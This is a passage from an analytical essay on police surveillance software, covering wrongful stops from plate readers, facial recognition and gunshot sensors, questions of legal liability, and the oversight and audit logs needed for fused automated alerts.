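Suppose an officer stops a car after software marks it "linked to shooting", and the driver's lawyer asks why. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which established reasonable suspicion, the officer has to point to specific facts. Saying that the system gave the car a high score offers a conclusion instead of those facts. The officer could do better by describing the evidence behind the score, for example that no other car left the area and that a caller described a similar one.

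If those facts are enough, the score adds little, and the judge can decide the case much as the court decided *Rickmon*. Otherwise, the prosecution needs the score to supply the missing suspicion and must show that the score is reliable.

An officer doesn't always need to know the facts that justify a stop. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone named in another department's bulletin, as long as the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. This rule is hard to apply to a fused alert because there may be no person who knew the facts and judged them sufficient. A department could solve this by having an analyst review the signals and write down the reasons before sending the alert.

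*Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog, may be the closest guide to proving that machine alerts are reliable. The Supreme Court held that a dog's performance in controlled tests can establish that its alerts are trustworthy, though a defendant may challenge the tests. The court gave less weight to records from the field because, when officers find no drugs after an alert, the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that were there earlier. SoundThinking makes nearly the same argument when police find no casings after a gunshot alert. The comparison helps the company only if it has good controlled tests that include fireworks as well as gunshots.

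For a fused score, the tests would also have to cover the signals in combination. In the earlier car example, police who stopped cars that triggered both alerts would stop between four and five unconnected drivers for every linked one if the two signals were independent, and about 55 if the second signal added nothing. Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. They might accept the first figure in a murder investigation, particularly for a brief stop, but it is hard to see how the second figure could be enough.

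### What happened after four mistakes

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving with four girls aged 6 to 17. Their plate reader had correctly read the number on her SUV, but matched it to a stolen motorcycle with the same plate number from Montana. Officers drew guns, made the girls lie face down on the pavement and handcuffed two of them. The officers could have caught the mismatch with a simple check of the state and type of vehicle. In 2024, Aurora agreed to pay $1.9 million. Prosecutors did not charge the officers, and the department suspended one of them for 160 hours.

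Detroit's case against Robert Williams began with a blurry picture of a man stealing watches. Facial recognition software returned an old driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match. Police then showed that photo in a lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. The contractor picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. The software and the contractor had both started from the same poor video and could easily mistake a lookalike for the thief, so the lineup was not the independent evidence it appeared to be.

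Williams's 2024 settlement paid $300,000 and, unusually, also changed police rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent, reliable evidence before putting a person identified by the software into a lineup. The department also had to train its officers on the technology's errors and audit cases back to 2017 in which facial recognition led to an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. A similar rule for fused alerts would require police to have some evidence that did not come from the same sensors or records.

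In Chicago, prosecutors combined evidence from two sensors in the case against Michael Williams, who is not related to the Detroit plaintiff. In May 2020, Williams drove a passenger with a gunshot wound to a hospital and said someone in another car had fired. The passenger died. Police had a ShotSpotter alert and silent video of Williams's car. Prosecutors argued that he had fired the shot inside the car, but they had no eyewitness, no gun and no clear motive.

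ShotSpotter's computer first classified the sound as fireworks, and a human reviewer changed the label to gunfire. Defense lawyers alleged that the company later changed the location to fit the police theory. The company denied this. More fundamentally, knowing when and where a gun was fired could not establish who fired it, and microphones meant for outdoor gunfire are a poor way to show that a shot came from inside a car. After the defense challenged the evidence, prosecutors withdrew it, and in July 2021 a judge dismissed the case at their request. Williams had spent nearly a year in jail, and he sued the city in 2022.

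| Case | Error | Missed check | Result | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise Green, San Francisco | Reader got a digit wrong | Compare the whole plate | $495,000 settlement | Green, then the city |
| Brittney Gilliam, Aurora | Number matched a motorcycle from another state | Compare the state and vehicle type | $1.9 million settlement, one suspension | Gilliam and the girls, then the city and one officer |
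| Robert Williams, Detroit | Wrong face match | Find evidence independent of the video | $300,000 settlement and new rules | Williams, then the city |
| Michael Williams, Chicago | Gunshot alert used to identify a shooter | Ask whether the sensors could support that claim | Charges dropped, then a lawsuit | Williams, through nearly a year in jail |

Misread plates still lead to lawsuits. Brandon Upchurch sued over a 2024 stop in Toledo, Ohio, in which a Flock plate reader had reportedly misread a 7 as a 2. Officers drew guns and a police dog bit him. As in San Francisco 15 years earlier, someone could have prevented the stop by reading the plate. The Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the Norfolk suit, lists on its news page a July 2026 article about other alleged wrongful stops, some at gunpoint.

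### Officers, cities and vendors

A person who sues an officer for violating the Constitution has to overcome qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually requires an earlier case with similar facts. The Ninth Circuit denied immunity to the sergeant in *Green*, partly because the law on pointing guns at compliant people was already clear. An officer who looks up a month of plate records would have a much stronger defense, since judges still disagree about whether that is a search.

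Qualified immunity is harder for plaintiffs to overcome when the technology is new, because the first person harmed in a new way has no earlier case to cite. Courts can also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, which leaves the next victim without a precedent too. Techdirt, a technology news site that opposes the doctrine, quotes appeals judge Don Willett, who called the result "Section 1983 meets Catch-22". Section 1983 is the federal law that lets people sue officials over constitutional violations.

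Even when plaintiffs win, officers almost never pay. Joanna Schwartz (2014) found in *Police Indemnification* that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in police misconduct cases in the departments studied. Cities don't have qualified immunity, but they are liable under Section 1983 only if a policy, a custom or inadequate training caused the violation. They usually pay for their officers even when they aren't liable themselves. The cost can be large enough to affect other services. Miller reports that on December 8, 2026, Chicago's council agreed to pay $20.75 million in four police misconduct cases, and that the city has to borrow the money. Those cases involved a range of misconduct, not only technology.

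Vendors are usually better protected. In their contracts, they commonly disclaim any promise that the product is free of errors, tell customers to verify its output, and cap their own liability at about a year's fees. If a city pays $300,000 a year under such a contract and a false alert leads to a $1.9 million settlement, the city could recover at most $300,000, and it would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract. That could be difficult under a contract like New York's ShotSpotter agreement, which used a formula that counted false alerts as successes.

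A cap on liability doesn't bind the driver, who never signed the contract, but a driver who sues a vendor faces other obstacles. Section 1983 mostly covers people acting with government authority, and a company that only supplies software may not meet that test. Under state negligence or product liability law, the company can argue that the officer's failure to check the alert caused the harm. The students in Baltimore County have sued Omnilert as well as officials, so their case may test these defenses.

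Vendors fairly argue that no plate reader can be perfect and that police know this. Making vendors pay for every misread plate could also encourage them to set thresholds so high that the software misses kidnappers' cars. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for problems they can control, such as hiding known error rates or showing an alert without the plate's state and the vehicle type. A city could prohibit these failures in the contract and exclude violations from the liability cap.

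### Getting the system's records

A defense lawyer can cross-examine an officer but needs the system's records to challenge its score. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defendant, but that duty may not cover records that only the vendor holds. Vendors also often claim their methods are trade secrets.

New Jersey courts have been relatively open to defendants' requests for information about the software used against them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, on the condition that it stay confidential. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same court applied similar reasoning to facial recognition. It ruled that Francisco Arteaga's lawyers were entitled to learn which software police had used, its error rates, how an analyst had edited the picture, and which other people had come up as candidates. The list of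 other candidates is especially useful because it can show that the defendant was one of many possible matches.

To challenge a fused alert, a defendant would need the original signals and their times, the threshold, any changes human reviewers made, and the other cars the software flagged. A court would also need the results of past alerts to judge their precision. Source code would often be less helpful, since a program can work as written and still combine two signals that depend on the same police records. This weakens the trade secret objection, because a vendor can disclose error rates and input data without revealing how its program works. Secrecy is easier to justify when records would reveal an informant or the location of a hidden camera, but a judge can review those records in private.

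Access to records in criminal cases doesn't help everyone. Most defendants plead guilty without a trial, and a driver whom police stop and release has no criminal case in which to demand them. In 2025 a police sergeant accused Chrisanna Elser, a Colorado woman, of stealing a package, relying partly on Flock records of her truck passing through town. Elser had to collect the evidence herself, and she showed where she had been with footage from her truck's own cameras, which someone with an older car might not have had. The police chief then dropped the charge.

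### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an accident happens, the nearest operator absorbs the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the institutions behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both accidents, much of the criticism fell on operators who had struggled with confusing automation.

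Detroit's response to Robert Williams's arrest fits the idea fairly well. James Craig, then the police chief, blamed sloppy investigative work, but he also estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. The detective work was poor, but a chief who expected so many errors also had reason to make rules about what must happen between a match and an arrest. The settlement later put some of that responsibility on the department.

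The crumple zone idea fits Aurora less well because it would excuse too much of what the officers did. They had a clear alert, an easy check and the authority to call off the stop, and they chose to point guns at children. Their department still shares the blame because it could have trained them better or set up the alert to display the vehicle type prominently.

Elish's idea describes who gets blamed better than who pays. In the three cases that ended in a settlement, the city paid, and the officers seem to have paid little or nothing. In Chicago, the harm fell first on Michael Williams, who had no control over the sensors, and not on any operator. In every case, the people whom police wrongly stop or arrest are harmed first, and a settlement years later repairs only part of that harm.

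An officer who stops a car because a screen shows "linked to shooting" would fit Elish's description better than anyone in these cases, because the officer would have to justify the stop in court despite having had no real way to check the link. Qualified immunity might spare the officer from paying damages, but it could also leave the driver without compensation unless the city is liable. The driver's best argument against the city would be that the department had a policy of making stops based on scores it had never tested, which would place responsibility on the officials who adopted the software.

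## Who checks the systems in daily use?

Courts usually hear about a surveillance system after police have stopped or arrested the wrong person. Several other bodies can act earlier, but their powers differ greatly.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Approve or refuse a purchase, set conditions, end a contract | Relies heavily on what police and vendors disclose |
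| Privacy commission | Question police in public and advise the council | The council can reject its advice |
| Inspector general | Examine police records and publish findings | Usually can't force police to change |
| Data protection authority (Europe) | Investigate, and order police to stop using data | Covers personal data, not every police decision |
| Police ethics panel | Review a project before police adopt it | Police can reject its advice |
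| Vendor | Change the software for every customer at once | Earns its money from police |

A council that approves a good policy may still not know how police have set up the software. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that the Border Patrol apparently had "back door" access to license plate data from at least ten local agencies in Washington State that had not explicitly authorized it. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's plate data. The city then shut down its cameras.

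### From impact report to annual review

Oakland, California, has had one of the stronger local surveillance ordinances since 2018. Before police acquire a surveillance technology or use an existing one in a new way, they must write an impact report and a proposed use policy. The report covers how the technology works, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties. The policy sets out what police may use the technology for, who can see the data and how long the department keeps them.

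The city's Privacy Advisory Commission discusses both documents in public and makes a recommendation. The council then votes, and can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no alternative that intrudes less would work as well. Every year, police report on how they used the technology, what it cost, what complaints they received and whether it worked. The council can then change the policy or withdraw its approval.

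This process is hard to apply to fusion software. A council might approve plate readers one year, gunshot sensors the next and drones the year after. If an update later lets a gunshot alert launch a drone, police could call this a new feature of a system the council had already approved. An ordinance could prevent this by requiring a new vote whenever software takes over a decision that a person used to make.

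### New York's POST Act

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in 2020, requires disclosure but not a vote. The police department must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner then has 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final policy. The commissioner can go ahead even if every comment is negative. For an "enhancement" of a technology already in use, the department only has to attach an addendum to the existing policy.

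The act also requires the city's inspector general for the police to check every year whether the department follows its policies. The first report, *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (NYC Department of Investigation, 2022), concluded that a full check was impossible. The department had published 36 policies, but many repeated the same general language and did not specify which agencies could get the data or how long police would keep it. An auditor has little to test when the rules are so vague that they are hard to break.

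The act's wording left another gap by requiring each policy to discuss whether the policy itself, but not the technology, could affect some groups more than others. Only five of the 36 policies addressed the technology's effects. A department could therefore promise to treat all drivers equally without mentioning that most of its plate readers were in one neighborhood.

The department also covered several technologies with a single policy, which let it add a new tool without the 90-day notice. NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) examines five tools that police introduced in 2023 without writing a new policy for any of them. The inspector general objected most strongly to police covering Digidog, a remote-controlled robot, under their policy on cameras. The office accepted addenda for the other four but found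 the policies still lacked required information.

One of those four was a phone app that shows officers police database records about a place when they point the camera at it. This is a modest form of fusion, and it didn't require a public comment period. By the same reasoning, software that links the city's existing cameras, plate readers and gunshot sensors might count as an enhancement of each.

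The reports have had some effect. The department had maintained that it was complying with the act, but it published a draft policy and opened a comment period when the mayor wanted to test weapons scanners in the subway in 2024, City & State (2024) reported. The council amended the act in 2025, and police revised their facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply, according to NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

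The NYC Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) states that by April 2026 the police had fully implemented 159 of the inspector general's 275 recommendations (58%) on all subjects and rejected 47 (17%). These figures count a recommendation to train staff the same as one to limit surveillance. In October 2025, two years after its first report on the city's gang database, the inspector general's office found that police still needed to explain what evidence was enough to add someone. This matters for sensor fusion because a vague database entry can raise a person's score in another system.

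In December 2024, the inspector general found that the police department had expanded its use of drones without following its supervision rules or chain of command, amNY reported. Jocelyn Strauber, who then headed the agency that includes the inspector general's office, testified two months later that auditing every surveillance technology each year was not feasible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). The office instead audits the technologies that concern the public most.

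Auditors can therefore take a long time to examine a reported problem. Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, a letter from public defenders in August 2025, asked the inspector general to examine facial recognition in the next audit. It described the case of Trevis Williams, whom police had arrested in April. Williams told reporters that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. The inspector general's report came out on November 17, 2026, almost 15 months after the letter. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, it found that police largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The act mainly requires the department to publish its rules, so complying with it does not prevent the department from arresting the wrong person.

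### Officers who misused license plate data

In August 2026 The Washington Post published an analysis of police and court records on the misuse of plate readers. Authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misuse or charged them with it, according to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

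Many of the cases had already appeared in local news, and the Institute for Justice had compiled some of them. Some victims found out when internal affairs investigators called them, and others by looking up their plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs from public records. In Georgia, Marci Bakely learned about the searches from the man making them, an ex-boyfriend who was a small-town police chief.

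The chief had searched for the license plates of Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The log recorded the searches, but he ran the department that was supposed to review it. In August 2025 a judge called his conduct "concerning" but denied Bakely a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators arrested him three months later, and he died before trial.

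The consequences for officers varied. A former California deputy got six years in prison for a stalking campaign that also included a hidden camera. A Kansas lieutenant got 18 months of probation. An Idaho sheriff who had repeatedly looked up his wife's car resigned but faced no charges, partly because misusing a plate reader was not a separate crime there. At least eight states have made such misuse a separate crime, and 13 require police to audit officers' searches.

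David Ulevitch, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in Flock, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Flock has about 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be roughly one per 3,000 users. But that figure includes only officers who were caught. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases in about a week. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, listed 279 incidents by December, although these also include wrongful stops and improper data sharing.

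Closer auditing also turned up more cases. In April, Flock introduced a tool called Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches, such as repeated searches for one plate. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that after audits in Georgia, Savannah fired six police employees and DeKalb County suspended eight. Savannah's mayor said that "the safeguards worked". The city did find the searches and act on them, but the safeguards did not prevent them.

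### What Flock changed

A week after the Post's analysis, Flock announced that it would require all its police customers to use Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, had told Forbes the year before that it wasn't the company's job "to police the police". In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) also promised to suspend a user's access automatically after abnormal activity and to require a case code for every search. Police can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

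The case code addresses a weakness in the logs, where the reasons officers enter can be too vague to check. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". A code makes a false reason easier to check, but an officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case. Logs can also be wrong about who ran a search. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track an ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

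Flock won't disclose how its tool decides that a search is abnormal, because officers could use the criteria to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves cities unable to judge how much misuse the tool misses. An outside auditor could test the tool confidentially by running fake suspicious searches and counting how many it flags. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), the police chief is also the Flock administrator in some towns, so the warnings there should go to someone outside the department.

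Flock also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods unless they change them. The Institute for Justice called the reforms "window dressing" and said understaffed auditors can't review the logs effectively. That criticism is fair about the storage period but too dismissive of the audit tool, which has already helped departments find misuse.

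Vendors can add safeguards faster than legislatures can. Flock Safety says in a notice that it blocks California searches containing certain words related to immigration or reproductive health care. But a word filter depends on officers entering honest reasons for their searches, and a Wisconsin officer charged over searches for a girlfriend's car had labeled them "welfare" checks. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed Flock's changes but argued that such safeguards should be required by law rather than left to one company.

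### The log an automated decision needs

A search log records that an officer looked up a plate. It can expose an officer who uses the system to stalk someone, but it doesn't show why software chose a particular car or which cars it missed, because no officer made those choices. If software sent a drone after a car because of a faulty score, every officer's search history could look normal.

The log for an automated tasking decision would need at least seven fields. The example uses the earlier case of a car with a 17.8% chance of being linked to an offense.

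| Field | Example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Route alert at 11:43 p.m.; records alert based on two old police reports | Do the signals share a source? |
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed May 3 | Did errors increase after an update? |
| Score | 17.8% | Are about 18% of such alerts correct? |
| Threshold | 9%, approved by a deputy chief | Who decided how many wrong alerts to accept? |
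| Action | Sent a drone to follow the car | Would a less intrusive action have been enough? |
| Human response | Pilot watched for 40 seconds and let the drone continue, citing a broken taillight | Did the person check anything new? |
| Outcome | Officers stopped the car and found no link | Was the alert right, and what happened to the driver? |

The log should also list the other cars and actions the software considered. Without that list, an auditor could see that a car scored 17.8% but not that another car scored 17.7% and got no attention because only one drone was available. The system should write the entries automatically, except for the human's reasons and the outcome, and send a copy to someone outside the department. Otherwise, the people under review could edit or delete the evidence.

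Flock's accuracy figure shows why the outcome field matters. Langley reports fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. An error enters that count only if someone notices and reports it, and an officer who stops the wrong car, apologizes and drives away may not report it. Flock also withholds alerts when the software is unsure of a plate. This probably prevents some wrongful stops, but the count doesn't include any wanted cars missed as a result.

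### Checking the cars that raised no alert

To find missed cases, an auditor has to examine some of the cars the software did not flag. A simple random sample would rarely work. In the earlier example, the route alert missed 10 of the 100 linked cars, and those 10 were among 94,915 cars without an alert. An auditor who checked 1,000 of these at random would find no missed car about nine times out of ten.

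It is more efficient to check more of the cars that scored just below the threshold and then adjust for the uneven sampling:

estimated missed cars in a group = missed cars found ÷ share of the group checked

Suppose eight of the ten missed cars are among 2,000 that scored just below the threshold. If the auditor checks 500 of these, or 25%, they will find about two, which gives an estimate of eight (2 ÷ 0.25). They should still check some cars with much lower scores, because the software might consistently give low scores to certain cars, such as those with temporary plates.

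Sampling can also reveal unequal treatment that the alerts conceal. In this invented example, the same software watches two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Linked cars flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Unconnected cars flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Linked cars missed | 10 | 40 |
| Unconnected cars not flagged | 49,500 | 9,500 |
| Share of linked cars missed | 20% | 50% |
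| Share of unconnected cars flagged | 1% | 5% |

The software is five times as likely to flag an innocent driver in South, and it misses half of the linked cars there. A department that looked only at alerts would see just the first three rows and conclude that the software treated the districts equally.

Auditors cannot easily learn whether an unflagged car was linked to an offense without investigating innocent drivers. They could start with cases that police solved in other ways, such as through a witness, and look up the score the system had given each car. This covers only solved cases, so it could miss the same offenses that police usually miss. Staged tests with police-owned cars would help fill that gap.

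These checks conflict with short storage periods. Deleting plate data after seven days protects drivers, but a case may take months to solve, and by then the unflagged cars' scores would be gone. Flock's plan to preserve data tied to an active investigation wouldn't solve this, because a car that nobody suspected has no case number. A city could keep a small random sample of the data in a separate system that only the auditor can open, and ban the use of that sample in investigations.

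### Binding duties and voluntary advice

Few existing rules require this kind of testing. The POST Act requires New York's police to publish policies, but they don't have to follow the inspector general's recommendations. State audit laws cover officers' searches. The EU's AI Act will require police to keep the logs of high-risk systems, but those logs are useful only if they contain the right fields and someone examines them.

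European data protection authorities have stronger powers than most American oversight bodies. They can order police to stop processing personal data, and some can impose fines. Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software.

Much of the guidance written specifically for police AI is voluntary. In 2023 Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed a covenant under which forces should use AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. AIPAS, a British research project, offers forces guidance on accountability. The UN crime research institute UNICRI and the police organization INTERPOL publish a toolkit on responsible AI for police worldwide. None of these gives a wrongly stopped driver a right to compensation or to see the score that led to the stop.

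Voluntary advice can still help a department that wants to improve, and a city can make it binding by writing it into a contract. A specific term such as "give the auditor every score and threshold within 30 days" would be easier to enforce than "be transparent."

### Does canceling a contract change oversight?

About 100 cities have turned off Flock cameras, rejected a deal or canceled a contract, according to a campaign database cited in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Denver switched to Axon under a one-year contract after residents objected to data sharing for immigration enforcement. Langley said the choice made little sense because Axon works with the federal immigration agency. Axon has large contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, including for body cameras and Tasers, but those contracts aren't evidence that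 it would share Denver's license plate data.

Switching vendors can change who has access to the data, which was the main concern in Denver. The short contract also gives the city an early chance to reconsider. But switching doesn't by itself change which officers can search, what reasons they must give or who reads the logs. Four of the Post's 50 cases involved Flock's competitors. In Bangor, Maine, cameras from Leonardo, another vendor, kept data longer than the 21 days state law allows, and the company's technicians could not fix the problem.

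Switching from Flock to another vendor could weaken oversight. A city would lose Flock's mandatory audits and case codes unless its new contract required something similar. Before switching, the city should get a copy of its old search logs, which it may need to investigate past misuse.

Canceling without a replacement has a clearer effect, because the city's cameras stop recording. Police also lose a tool that helps them find stolen cars and missing people, and neighboring cities may still record residents who drive through.

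Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told NPR that he worries far more about systems that combine plate readers with drones, gunshot detectors and other tools than about plate readers alone. He said these combined systems have drawn almost no large public protests. A city that replaces its plate readers but keeps its fusion platform would still need to find out how that platform selects people to watch.
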